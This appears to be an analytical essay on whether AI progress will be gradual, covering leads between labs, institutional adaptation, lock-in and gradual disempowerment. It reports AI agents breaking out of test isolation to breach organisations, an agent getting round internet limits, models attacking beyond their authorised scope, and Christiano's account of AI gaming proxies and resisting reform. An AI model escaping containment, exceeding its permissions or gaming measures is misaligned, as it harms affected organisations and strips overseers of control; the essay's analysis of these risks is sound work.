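He compares two projects to identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway, one three seconds after the other. If each gains 3 metres per second of speed every second, the first car is 13.5 metres ahead when the second sets off and 76.5 metres ahead seven seconds later. But the second car still passes every point three seconds after the first. Projects that keep all their ideas secret behave like this. Having more ideas makes research faster, so the gap in ideas grows while the gap in time stays the same.

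In practice, projects also use one another's published work. Kokotajlo supposes that the leader discovers only 10% of its new ideas itself and gets the other 90% from public sources. This is like a wind that pushes both cars equally and provides 90% of the leading car's acceleration. The distance between the cars still grows a little, but the second car covers it in much less time because the wind speeds it up too.

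An example with invented numbers illustrates the size of the effect. Suppose two firms each gain 100 ideas a year and the leader is 300 ideas ahead, which is a three-year lead. Research everywhere then becomes ten times faster. Each year both firms get 900 public ideas, while the leader finds 100 of its own and the rival finds 80. After a year the leader is 320 ideas ahead, but the rival now gains 980 a year and would reach the leader's current position in about four months.

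At the old pace, thirty years of progress produced 3,000 ideas. If both firms had kept everything secret, the leader would have stayed three years ahead, which at the new pace is also 3,000 ideas. With 90% of ideas public, the leader is ahead by about 300. Faster progress adds more ideas to each month of the lead but also shortens the lead, and the two effects nearly cancel out.

Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout such a takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century. He told a commenter that the corrected argument supports nearly the opposite of his original conclusion. This argument probably supports the third premise better than the claim that nobody can keep secrets does, because it holds even if the leader keeps some secrets.

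He still thought that leads of 0.3 to 3 years were common and would probably be enough for a decisive advantage if they lasted. He also thought that one company could gain such an advantage if it did about 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years.

Kokotajlo gives no calculation for the 30% case, but the example above can provide a rough one. The table shows how long the leader would take to extend its lead from 300 ideas to 3,000 if the rival finds 80 ideas of its own for every 1,000 the leader gains.

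| Share of the leader's new ideas that it finds itself | Progress 10 times faster | Progress 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 135 years | 13.5 years |
| 30% | 12 years | 15 months |

On these assumptions, Kokotajlo is right about the 30% case if progress is very fast. At ten times the old speed, the company would have to keep its secrets for twelve years, during which rivals could hire away its staff. The table leaves out leaks, which would lengthen these times. It also leaves out that a firm with more ideas tends to do research faster, which would shorten them.

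Kokotajlo also found that Christiano agreed with him that a major power could plausibly pull ahead and win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time as progress accelerated. Christiano doubted only that a smaller organisation such as a company could do it. Kokotajlo answered that a company might gain control of a government instead of fighting it.

### How far behind the followers are

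Some companies publish "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run. These models are a useful test of the premise because their makers can't take them back once people have downloaded them. Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026, the best open models were on average four months behind the best closed ones on its capabilities index. Its previous estimate, for 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

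Four months is probably a low estimate. Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from resampled test results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5% of the recalculations. When it required a strictly higher score, the lag was six months. The average gap was 8 points, or about seven months of progress at the index's usual 14 points a year. Open models also tend to do worse on private tests, which developers can't prepare for. *How far behind are open models?*, written by the people who run one such test, estimates that the gap is almost twice as large as public benchmarks suggest.

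Chinese companies make many of the best open models. Epoch AI reports that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

The lag is similar in hacking, where a lead could be especially dangerous. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models from four to seven months earlier, whereas AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months for previous open models. But CAISI, the American government's counterpart, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag of GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, at six to seven months.

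All of these figures measure how far behind the follower has been. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, distinguishes how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level from how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. Kokotajlo's lead in time is the second kind, which nobody can measure in advance. AISI saw some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in April 2026, from the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If an open model matches the February frontier, we can't infer from that when anyone will match the April frontier.

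Forecasts can also overstate the gap. According to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that rivalled the best from Anthropic and OpenAI on important benchmarks. But Amodei was talking only about hacking, and Epoch AI's October estimate is at the low end of his range, so he may have been roughly right.

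SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up?* describes a cycle in which a leading company makes an advance and jumps ahead, and then others work out how it was done and catch up. This has happened in the periods of early scaling, reasoning models and AI agents. Such a cycle produces a lasting winner only if the same company keeps making the advances.

So far the leading AI companies have been close together. On Epoch AI's list from May 2026, the standard versions of the best models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta scored between 155.1 and 158.2. That spread is less than three months of progress and within the margin of error. An American company that wanted to dominate the world would first have to get well ahead of its American competitors.

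### Computing power and withheld models

The strongest evidence against the premise concerns computing power, which competitors can't copy. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Companies with less computing power could try to make up the difference by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods or learning from the leaders' models.

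Epoch AI doubts that companies with less money will invent faster than richer ones, which can run more experiments and pay more for researchers. They can catch up by copying methods, as academics nearly did when they came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. But a company that copies a method still has to train a new model, which might take three months, and the leaders can copy methods too.

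The most helpful shortcut is distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It might let a company come close to the leaders' results with several times less computing power, though the evidence is patchy. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that all the shortcuts together don't make up for a tenfold disadvantage in computing power, and it thinks the gap between American and Chinese models is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years. It also notes that companies with more computing power can run more AI on their own research, which could widen the gap.

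Distillation works only if other companies can use the stronger model. In Kokotajlo's comparison, a company weakens the wind when it keeps its best model to itself or to selected customers. Some companies already do this. OpenAI said in September 2026 that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. Epoch AI's index can miss withheld models, so the true lead may be longer than the published one.

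A company that withholds a model gives up sales that would have paid for research, while its rivals can still earn money from work that doesn't need the best model. Mozilla's technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, told Axios that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that restricting access to dangerous capabilities gains a few months at most. They want governments to use that time to strengthen the defences of hospitals, schools and power grids. But they concede that attackers don't have to wait for slow organisational adoption, so the "game of decades" doesn't apply to them.

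A lead of even a few months can matter a lot in hacking. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, an open model several months behind the frontier, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. A government with sole use of a better model might break into a great many systems before anyone else caught up.

### When a lead would be decisive

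If most research stays public and companies keep selling access to their best models, one actor can gain a lead big enough to dominate the world only if takeoff is very fast. By Kokotajlo's thirty-year standard, a four-month lead would be enough only if progress were 90 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution, and a seven-month lead only if it were about 50 times faster. The leader would also have to stay that many months ahead while public progress was narrowing the gap.

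Concentrated research could produce the same result without such speed, but it would take longer. In the example above, a company that found 30% of its new ideas itself took twelve years at ten times the old pace. A country is more likely than a company to achieve this, since the largest gap in computing power is between leading American companies and their Chinese rivals. If a government combined the work of several leading companies and kept the results secret, it would remove the competition among them that now keeps any one company's lead short.

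Even in a slow takeoff, a leader could gain a lasting advantage by withholding access to its AI if it wanted something more limited than dominance in every field. A state with a few months' sole use of an exceptional hacking system might sabotage a rival's AI programme or steal its research, turning a short lead into a longer one. How decisive this would be depends on whether the rival could recover after catching up. It could fix its software and rebuild a damaged data centre, but it might not be able to undo a military defeat.

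## Whether institutions adapt in time

Slow diffusion and close competition would give people time to respond to AI, but that time only helps if they use it. The argument's fourth premise is that institutions (laws, agencies, courts and the rules companies set for themselves) change as problems come to light. Political scientists have good evidence that institutions can change profoundly without a crisis. Whether they can change fast enough for AI is a separate question, which had an early test in the summer of 2026.

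### Transformation without a rupture

The studies in Streeck and Thelen's *Beyond Continuity* (2005) found "incremental but cumulatively transformative" institutional change in rich economies such as Germany, France and Japan. Streeck and Thelen argued that much of what happens is missing from critical juncture theory, in which institutions change in short bursts and mostly stay on course in between.

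In their account, the people who make rules can't foresee every case or supervise every official, so practice never quite matches the text. People who lost the fight over the original rule can use that gap to get some of what they wanted, without waiting for a war or a depression.

In displacement, an arrangement that already existed on the margins slowly replaces the dominant one. *Characterising institutional change* (2011), a blog post on the book, gives the example of market liberalisation in the 1980s. Many economies already had liberal arrangements, but these became dominant only then.

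In layering, people change what old rules do by adding new ones to them. In 1991, for example, France introduced a 1.1% tax on most kinds of income to help pay for a welfare state that had relied mainly on payroll contributions. By 1998 the rate was 7.5%, and the tax had replaced most of what employees paid in health contributions.

Drift means that the people in charge leave a rule alone while circumstances change. Congress kept the US federal minimum wage at $7.25 an hour from 2009 to 2025, and inflation cut its purchasing power by about a third without anyone having to vote for a reduction.

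In conversion, people use an existing rule for a new purpose. A German law of 1897 gave craft associations control of apprenticeships, partly to strengthen small artisans against the labour movement. Over the following decades, the same system came to train industrial workers, and trade unions helped to run it.

Streeck and Thelen thought the focus on critical junctures was misleading because it attributed real change to outside shocks and treated everything between them as continuity or minor adjustment. A scholar looking for the year France remade its welfare finances would find several modest tax rises and might conclude that little had happened.

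This research partly supports the gradualists, since it shows that institutions can change a great deal in small steps. But drift is also gradual change, and it happens when institutions fail to adapt. The French reform took seven years, which would be a long time to wait for a rule about AI.

### Why reformers often fail

Capoccia, in *When do institutions “bite”?*, accepts that gradual change is common, but he argues that theories of gradual change make institutions look too easy to reshape. They concentrate on the challengers and understate how existing rules help incumbents channel, delay or prevent reform.

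The categories that laws use can slow institutional change. When many connected laws classify people or actions in the same way, the classification starts to seem natural. Reformers then have to spend time and money arguing against it, while judges and officials protect their reputations by sticking to it. In the 1960s and 1970s, American reformers failed to introduce a guaranteed annual income, partly because the distinction between "deserving" and "undeserving" poor was well established.

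Capoccia's longer example is West Germany. After the war, its constitution, statutes and court decisions all distinguished legitimate politics from activity that threatened the "liberal-democratic fundamental order". The distinction covered parties, associations, free speech and public employment. The political vetting of civil servants caused an international controversy that peaked in the 1970s, but the controversy didn't substantially change how officials and courts interpreted the rules.

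The other way is to control timing. Incumbents who decide when a reform comes to a vote can wait until the public has lost interest and the coalition behind it has fallen apart.

Timing is a serious problem for AI policy because public anger about an incident may last a few weeks, while a law can take more than a year to pass. A company that opposes the law may only need to delay the vote until the anger fades. Entrenched legal categories might be more helpful, because it will be harder to give an AI system real authority if liability, employment and medical law all treat AI as a product for which some person is responsible. So the resistance that Capoccia describes can protect human control as well as obstruct reform.

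### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor have a more direct reason for thinking that people can stay in control. They argue that an AI system's power depends both on its capability and on what people let it do. *AGI is not a milestone* criticises Dario Amodei's definition of "powerful AI" for mixing the two. Amodei begins with things a system can do, such as proving unsolved theorems and writing extremely good novels. He then adds things people would have to let it do, such as acting on the internet, ordering materials and directing experiments.

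A laboratory can produce the first set of abilities by training a model. The second set also requires somebody to give the model an internet connection, a budget and permission to use them. People can refuse to provide these no matter how capable the model is, so Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that there is no critical point at which humanity must lose control. They also expect businesses to have strong incentives, as with self-driving cars, not to deploy AI without adequate oversight, and they want regulation to strengthen these incentives where necessary.

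Narayanan and Kapoor also don't think that control depends on alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers intend. In 2025, they wrote that control without alignment didn't seem particularly hard. Engineers already limit ordinary software by giving each program access only to what its task requires.

dkalish, in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, locates the heart of the dispute here. People who expect superintelligence think that more capability more or less inevitably brings more power. Narayanan and Kapoor think that this step depends on institutions, incentives and regulation.

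Their inference is valid if people decide how much power a system gets. But some capabilities are ways of gaining power. A system that is good at finding security holes may get access that nobody gave it, and a persuasive one may talk somebody into giving it access. Such a system might also find a way past the barrier meant to contain it. The distinction between capability and power therefore works less well for systems that can break into computers, as the leading ones could by 2026.

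People who are able to refuse AI agents more freedom may still grant it. A company whose competitors give their agents more freedom may feel that it has to do the same. Narayanan and Kapoor have shown that people still make this decision however capable AI becomes, but not how they will make it.

### Resilience or restriction

This view leads to a policy of resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay sorts resilience measures into four groups: those that protect democratic institutions and civil society, those that build the technical and policy capacity that defence requires, those that would help whatever course AI takes, and those that make sense only if AI remains under human control.

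The main alternative is nonproliferation, which means limiting who can get dangerous AI. The journalist Derek Thompson accepts the gradualist account of jobs but thinks that AI's dangerous abilities can surprise even its developers, and that this may justify extraordinary restrictions on what companies release. In their reply for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan call an intervention more extraordinary the more it acts on predicted harms, restricts people who aren't directly responsible for them, or bypasses normal lawmaking.

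They argue that nuclear nonproliferation took an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. It was somewhat enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. The methods for building AI, however, are well known, and rivals catch up within months. A government trying to stop the spread of dangerous AI would therefore need increasingly strict controls, from controlling chips to licensing models and perhaps restricting what researchers may publish. The effort could also collapse if training models became much cheaper, leaving a country that had relied on it badly prepared.

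AI has something like a physical bottleneck, since rivals can't copy a leader's computing power. But computing power limits who can train the best model far more than who can use an already public one. This is one reason Kapoor and Narayanan expect export controls on chips to have little effect.

The argument's best evidence for resilience comes from computer security. Early internet worms did billions of dollars of damage, and 15-year-olds brought down leading websites. Software companies responded by paying people to report flaws, improving browsers and operating systems, and distributing fixes more reliably. Automated tools that find flaws on a scale no person could match have been freely available for years, and they have mostly helped defenders, who have better access to their own systems. The American government tried to restrict encryption software and opened a criminal investigation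 of a programmer. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

Someone who wants to make a biological weapon needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information. Governments can require companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA without restricting AI, and the screening also works against attackers who don't use AI.

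*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) takes the opposite view, that limiting the spread of advanced AI capabilities will be important. One of its open research questions is how much proliferation would make an "off switch" for AI infeasible. If such a level exists, it would be a point of no return that the world could reach gradually, through successive model releases. Making hospitals and power grids more resilient wouldn't restore the ability to switch AI off.

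Governments could use any delay gained by restriction to build defences, but resilience has a more practical weakness. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that it requires legislators to provide money, agencies to cooperate and many local bodies to act, and that the American federal government does this badly. In May 2026 they had still seen no concrete federal action, even on measures that both camps support, such as transparency and auditing. Their argument for what governments should do is fairly good, but it gives little reason to expect that governments will do it.

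### The summer of 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). METR's independent investigation found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents took part. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency.

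The companies responded before any government did. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). In September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed Anthropic to having outside evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match this. On 29 September, six companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees.

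| Response | Days after the attack ended |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face discloses the attack | 3 |
| OpenAI traces it to its own agents | 7 |
| OpenAI announces a training pause | 36 |
| OpenAI and outside investigators publish reports | 44 |
| Anthropic commits itself to outside evaluators | 61 |
| Six companies sign the White House accord | 78 |

Eleven weeks is quick for an agreement between a government and an industry. But no law required the pauses or the outside evaluators, and the accord is also voluntary and unenforceable, although NDTV Profit reported that President Trump called it "morally binding". Companies can drop such promises, as Anthropic did in February 2026 with its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, which Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

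Binding rules took longer. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, but it doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027, about eighteen months later. It requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. California passed a similar law in 2025. Both laws passed before the July incidents, so legislators don't always wait for a disaster.

The European Union's AI Act would have imposed duties on high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to December 2027. It also postponed the duties for AI in regulated products to August 2028. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, in the National Law Review, reports that the law took effect on 27 July, which was two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. The postponed duties wouldn't have prevented that attack, and the same law added bans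 on AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material. Still, the EU moved the original deadline only days before it arrived, after companies had had years to prepare.

How much anyone fixed is less clear. OpenAI contained the agents involved and tightened its internal controls. Then, on 20 September, an agent in training got round limits on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped that run and, within five days, announced a much broader pause covering its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in tests.

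OpenAI had learned to respond faster than it did the first time, when it took five weeks to announce a pause, but it had not solved how to keep agents inside their limits. Newer models may also be making this harder. Britain's AISI gave an early version of GPT-6 Astra a simulated task with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. The model completed an attack that nobody had asked for in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web. Some of the increase may reflect greater skill, but a more skilful agent is also harder to contain.

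A gradualist could reasonably answer that people had set up the tests badly and that better engineering would have kept the agents in. That may be right, but the engineering has to be very good. Suppose each of 1,200 agents independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of escaping. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 70%, and one may be enough if it can tell the others how it escaped.

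### Harms that outrun the response

Institutions learn from mistakes only if the harm is visible, limited and develops more slowly than they respond. The attack on Hugging Face met these conditions fairly well. Hugging Face noticed the attack and disclosed it within days, and the damage was limited enough for Nvidia to confirm a $12.93 billion purchase of the company seven weeks later.

Other harms may be less visible. Anthropic disclosed its three breaches more than three months after the earliest test involved. European law already requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, but the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that the scope of that duty is legally uncertain. If a company's lawyers decide not to report an incident, regulators can't respond to it.

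The size of the harm an institution faces also depends on how quickly it responds. Suppose a harm doubles every four months. A company that responds in two months faces a harm about 1.4 times its original size, while a legislature that takes eighteen months faces one about 23 times as large. If the first serious failure is large enough, no one will have a chance to learn from it.

Gradualists reply that resilience doesn't require anyone to foresee the particular harm. A hospital that can restore its records after an attack is safer whether the attacker is a criminal gang or an AI agent. Forecasts are also a poor basis for rules. Narayanan and Kapoor observed in 2025 that AI had not manipulated elections in the way many people had predicted, while few had foreseen "AI psychosis". Finally, most harms arrive as people adopt AI, so anything that slows adoption also gives institutions more time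 to adapt.

This is a good reply for harms that spread through ordinary use, such as a biased hiring system or gradual job losses. It works less well for attacks by hackers, who don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, or for agents that escape from a test.

The reply also depends on two rather different views of institutions. To explain why diffusion is slow, Narayanan and Kapoor mention air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks are obvious. Regulators, courts and legislatures are often just as slow. They may keep up with changes that must pass through similarly slow organisations, but the attack on Hugging Face was over in three days.

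## How options can close without a decisive moment

Options can close gradually, without a single moment that settles the outcome. Gradualists expect institutions to correct AI's harmful effects as they appear, but this relies on the rarely stated assumption that the outcome stays open unless a single moment settles it. A small town, for example, can lose its railway, its employers and finally its school over forty years. By the end it may be unable to get any of them back, although nobody can name the year in which it became too late.

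### How small events choose a winner

In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, the economist W. Brian Arthur (1983) imagines an island where cars arrive at about the same time and drivers don't mind which side of the road they use. Each side becomes more attractive as more people choose it. Once one side gets far enough ahead by chance, everybody joins it. A dog running into the road at the right time might have decided which side.

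Many technologies also become more useful to each user as more people adopt them, which economists call increasing returns. Arthur gives the example of supersonic aircraft, which improved rapidly once engineers had experience of flying them. He finds that under increasing returns the worse technology can win, and that nobody can predict the winner from what buyers want. Small accidents affect the result instead of averaging out, and small incentives can't change it afterwards.

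Arthur's model has two technologies, A and B, and two equally common kinds of buyer, who arrive in an unpredictable order. One kind starts out preferring A and the other B. Suppose, for illustration, that a buyer gets 10 from their preferred technology and 5 from the other, plus 1 for each person who has already adopted the one they choose. Buyers who prefer B keep choosing it until A is six adopters ahead. Then they switch to A as well, and nobody buys B again.

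With these numbers, it takes 36 purchases on average for either technology to get six ahead. Each of those purchases shifts A's chance of winning by one-twelfth, or about 8 percentage points. The market therefore has a point of no return, but the purchase that reaches it is no more important than any of the earlier ones.

Arthur (1989) notes in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* that ordinary taxes and subsidies don't easily dislodge the winning technology. Buyers who try to guess what later buyers will choose can make lock-in worse.

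### Why harmful lock-in may be rare

The best-known critics of Arthur's theory were the economists Liebowitz and Margolis. In *Path Dependence, Lock-in, and History* (1995), they pointed out that old choices can persist for different reasons. Someone may part their hair on the left for life and lose nothing by it. A choice may also turn out badly even though nobody could have known better at the time. Markets fail only if people stay with something they know to be worse when a feasible switch would leave them better off. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that old choices often persist, but they think this failure is much rarer than people claim.

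Liebowitz and Margolis (1998), in *Path Dependence*, criticize an example of Arthur's in which technology A gives its first adopter a payoff of 10 and technology B gives only 4, but B's payoff grows three times as fast with each adoption. With about a hundred adopters, everyone would get 20 from A or 34 from B. If each person takes whichever payoff is higher at the time, they all choose A. But if someone owns B, the owner can pay people to adopt it early. Making up the difference for the first twenty adopters would cost about 60, and the whole group would gain about 1,400 from the switch. Buyers who can foresee a hundred other adopters might choose B without any payment.

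Liebowitz and Margolis's account of real cases is also less alarming than the popular one. They found that August Dvorak himself supervised a US Navy study supporting the common claim that typists are stuck with QWERTY although his keyboard layout is much faster. Other studies showed little or no advantage for his layout. In home video, the Beta format had a two-year head start on VHS but lost because VHS tapes could hold a whole film or football game. Broadcasters cared more about editing and standardised on Beta.

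These objections are fairly convincing for products. If companies adopt a poor AI agent, a rival can make money by selling them a better one and helping them switch. Liebowitz and Margolis are much less confident outside markets. They concede that bad arrangements such as slavery and despotic government might last a very long time, because the people who would gain from a change can't make an enforceable contract to pay off the people in power. People who worry about lock-in from AI mostly worry about power and values, and a rival can't sell people an accountable government the way it can sell them a better product.

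### How early draws settle an urn

The Pólya urn, a standard example from probability theory, shows that some steps in a gradual process can affect the outcome more than others. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Somebody draws a ball at random, puts it back with another ball of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. The share of red balls eventually settles, but at the start every final share from 0% to 100% is equally likely.

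We can measure how much remains unsettled by the variance in the final share, the usual measure of how widely the possible results are spread. On average, the first n draws remove n ÷ (n + 2) of that variance.

| Draws so far | Variance removed so far | Part of the remaining variance that the next draw removes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 33% |
| 1 | 33% | 25% |
| 2 | 50% | 20% |
| 8 | 80% | 9% |
| 98 | 98% | 1% |

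The first draw matters more than any other, but it doesn't settle the result. If it is red, blue still has a one-in-four chance of ending up with the majority. The first eight draws remove four-fifths of the variance, and the thousands that follow remove the rest.

Suppose someone could choose the ball on one draw instead of leaving it to chance, while the urn is evenly split. Choosing red on the first draw raises the expected final share of red by 17 percentage points. The same choice raises it by 4.5 points on the ninth draw and by half a point on the ninety-ninth.

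A late change is still possible, but it takes more effort. To cut red's share from a half to a quarter, someone has to add as many blue balls as there are balls of both colors in the urn. That takes 2 balls at the beginning and 100 after 98 draws. In a process like this, gradual change is therefore a reason to act early.

AI's spread may not follow the urn model. A single law can change thousands of decisions at once, and old decisions can lose their force as equipment wears out and people retire. It's also hard to say how far the process has gone. Most American firms still don't use AI, which suggests that adoption is at an early stage, but a handful of companies already own most of the computing power, so the process may be well advanced there.

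### When damage accumulates

The urn illustrates how choices become harder to change, but some writers fear that gradual change could end in disaster. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a collapse from which humanity's prospects never recover. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, quotes Ord's view that such a catastrophe must by its nature be "the decisive moment of human history". The decisive hypothesis, as she calls it, is that AI would cause one through an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent system taking over.

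Kasirzadeh's alternative is the accumulative hypothesis. It holds that many smaller disruptions, none of them close to fatal, gradually weaken a society's ability to recover, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. These disruptions include manipulation, false information, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and job losses. She thinks they could be an early part of existential risk, though people usually treat them as a separate matter of AI ethics.

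Her account still ends with a triggering event, which a critic might call the decisive moment. But the trigger could be quite ordinary. Suppose a country faces five serious crises in fifty years and normally has a 90% chance of recovering from each one. It has a 59% chance of getting through all five. If accumulated damage lowers its chance of recovering from each crisis to 50%, its chance of getting through all five falls to 3%, even though the crises are no worse. Historians would probably name the collapse after the last crisis, but most of the opportunity to prevent it came earlier, while the damage was accumulating.

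*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as a risk with many agents and no single defining event. Governments would therefore have to manage much of this risk after AI companies release their systems, by influencing how society integrates AI and meets people's needs. Testing each model before release would catch only part of the problem, because the harm comes from many systems together.

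The accumulative hypothesis holds only if damage builds up faster than people repair it. People sometimes repair it fast enough, as they did after the early internet worms. Anyone who predicts a slow collapse therefore has to explain why people would stop making such repairs, and two other accounts offer possible explanations.

### Getting what people can measure

Christiano gave one explanation in *What failure looks like* (2019). The first half of the post begins with the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that aren't. It's easy to check whether an advertisement persuaded someone to vote for a candidate, but much harder to check whether it helped them work out which candidate would create the kind of society they want. Trial and error works well on the first kind of goal because every attempt gets a clear score, and machine learning is a very powerful form of trial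 and error.

Society already pursues many goals through measurable substitutes. Police forces try to reduce reported crime, and companies try to increase profits. These substitutes work reasonably well as long as nobody is too good at pursuing them. A police force with very capable AI might find that the easiest way to reduce complaints is to discourage people from making them, or to hide its own failures.

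At first people would notice such problems and choose better measures, which Christiano expects to work for a while. But as the systems become more complicated, people would need AI to find the faults and design the new measures, and that AI would also learn by pursuing something measurable. Eventually, attempts at large-scale reform would meet resistance from millions of systems that each pursue a simple goal.

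Christiano doubts there would be any one point at which people agreed that things had gone wrong. Many would vaguely sense a problem, but they would also be getting richer, and educated people would reasonably disagree about whether the new arrangements were worse than corporate lobbying had been. He calls this "going out with a whimper". The second half of his post describes a more sudden failure, in which influence-seeking AI systems stop cooperating during a crisis.

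In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, he also explained why people couldn't just undo the changes. If they had delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI employees, they would have no other way to get it done, and the AI systems could stop them from trying to undo the changes.

The argument assumes that people's ability to judge results improves much more slowly than AI's ability to produce them, which may be wrong. AI could also help voters check claims or spot misleading statistics, and people would pay for a newspaper that did this well. Christiano himself says we should expect the problem if researchers fail to make AI systems try to do what people intend.

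### Needing people less

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control even if each AI system does what its owner asks. In the paper's view, economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well for two reasons. First, people steer them deliberately, by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. Second, none of them can run without people, so the people in charge have to keep everyone else reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative. The paper argues that we easily overlook the second reason because we have never seen a society without it.

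In the United States, wages have made up about 60% of output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Companies mostly produce what households want because households have money, and households have money mainly because companies need workers. If AI takes over the work, more of the income goes to the owners of AI and to AI systems' own operations, and companies have less reason to produce what households want.

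Culture has had a similar safeguard. An ideology that ruined the communities that believed in it tended to disappear with them. Such an ideology could last longer and do more harm if AI systems kept spreading it.

A state needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and any of them can refuse to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits to a "rentier state", which is funded by income such as oil revenue and so depends less on its citizens. Rentier states can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite and ignore most other people. A state with automated police could also stop a protest before it became dangerous.

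People would normally use one of these systems to correct another, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that this can backfire. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. Households can buy things again, but they now depend on the government for their income, and it no longer needs their taxes. Companies can also turn economic power against the other systems. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to influence laws and public attitudes. Companies and countries that keep people in charge may also lose to competitors that don't.

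A simple model with invented numbers shows how this could create a point of no return that nobody notices. The economy, culture and the state each start with the same score, from 0 to 100, for how well they respond to people. Each loses 4 points a year as AI replaces people, and pressure from the other two restores points equal to 5% of its current score. The gains and losses are equal at a score of 80. Above 80, the scores rise. If they start at 78, they fall by only 0.1 points in the first year and about 1.3 in the first ten, but the decline speeds up and they reach zero after about 75 years.

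People can still rescue the systems by strengthening the repair from 5% to 6%, which would let any score above about 67 recover. Starting from a score of 78, they have about 39 years to do this. In the year when this reform stops being enough, the score falls by less than one point, as it did the year before. A stronger reform would still work then.

The least certain step in the argument is that governments will respond to people less if they need them less. Norway has earned a great deal from oil since the 1970s and is still a democracy, which suggests that good institutions can survive if they exist before the money arrives. But Norway still needs its people to work and pay taxes, so it isn't a test of the extreme case that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

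### Whether people would resist

In all three accounts, people lose influence for decades without managing to stop it. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) considers this implausible. He criticises Kasirzadeh, and Kulveit and colleagues, for including only feedback that makes matters worse and for treating people almost as spectators. In his view, both accounts leave out the conflict that usually accompanies major technological change.

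English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. Jedlička sees early signs of similar resistance in hunger strikes against AI companies, attempts to poison training data, and the American screenwriters' demands in 2023 for rules on AI. Many of the people whose jobs AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may organise better than the loom breakers did. He imagines a conflict between groups whose living depends on AI and groups that have lost out because of it.

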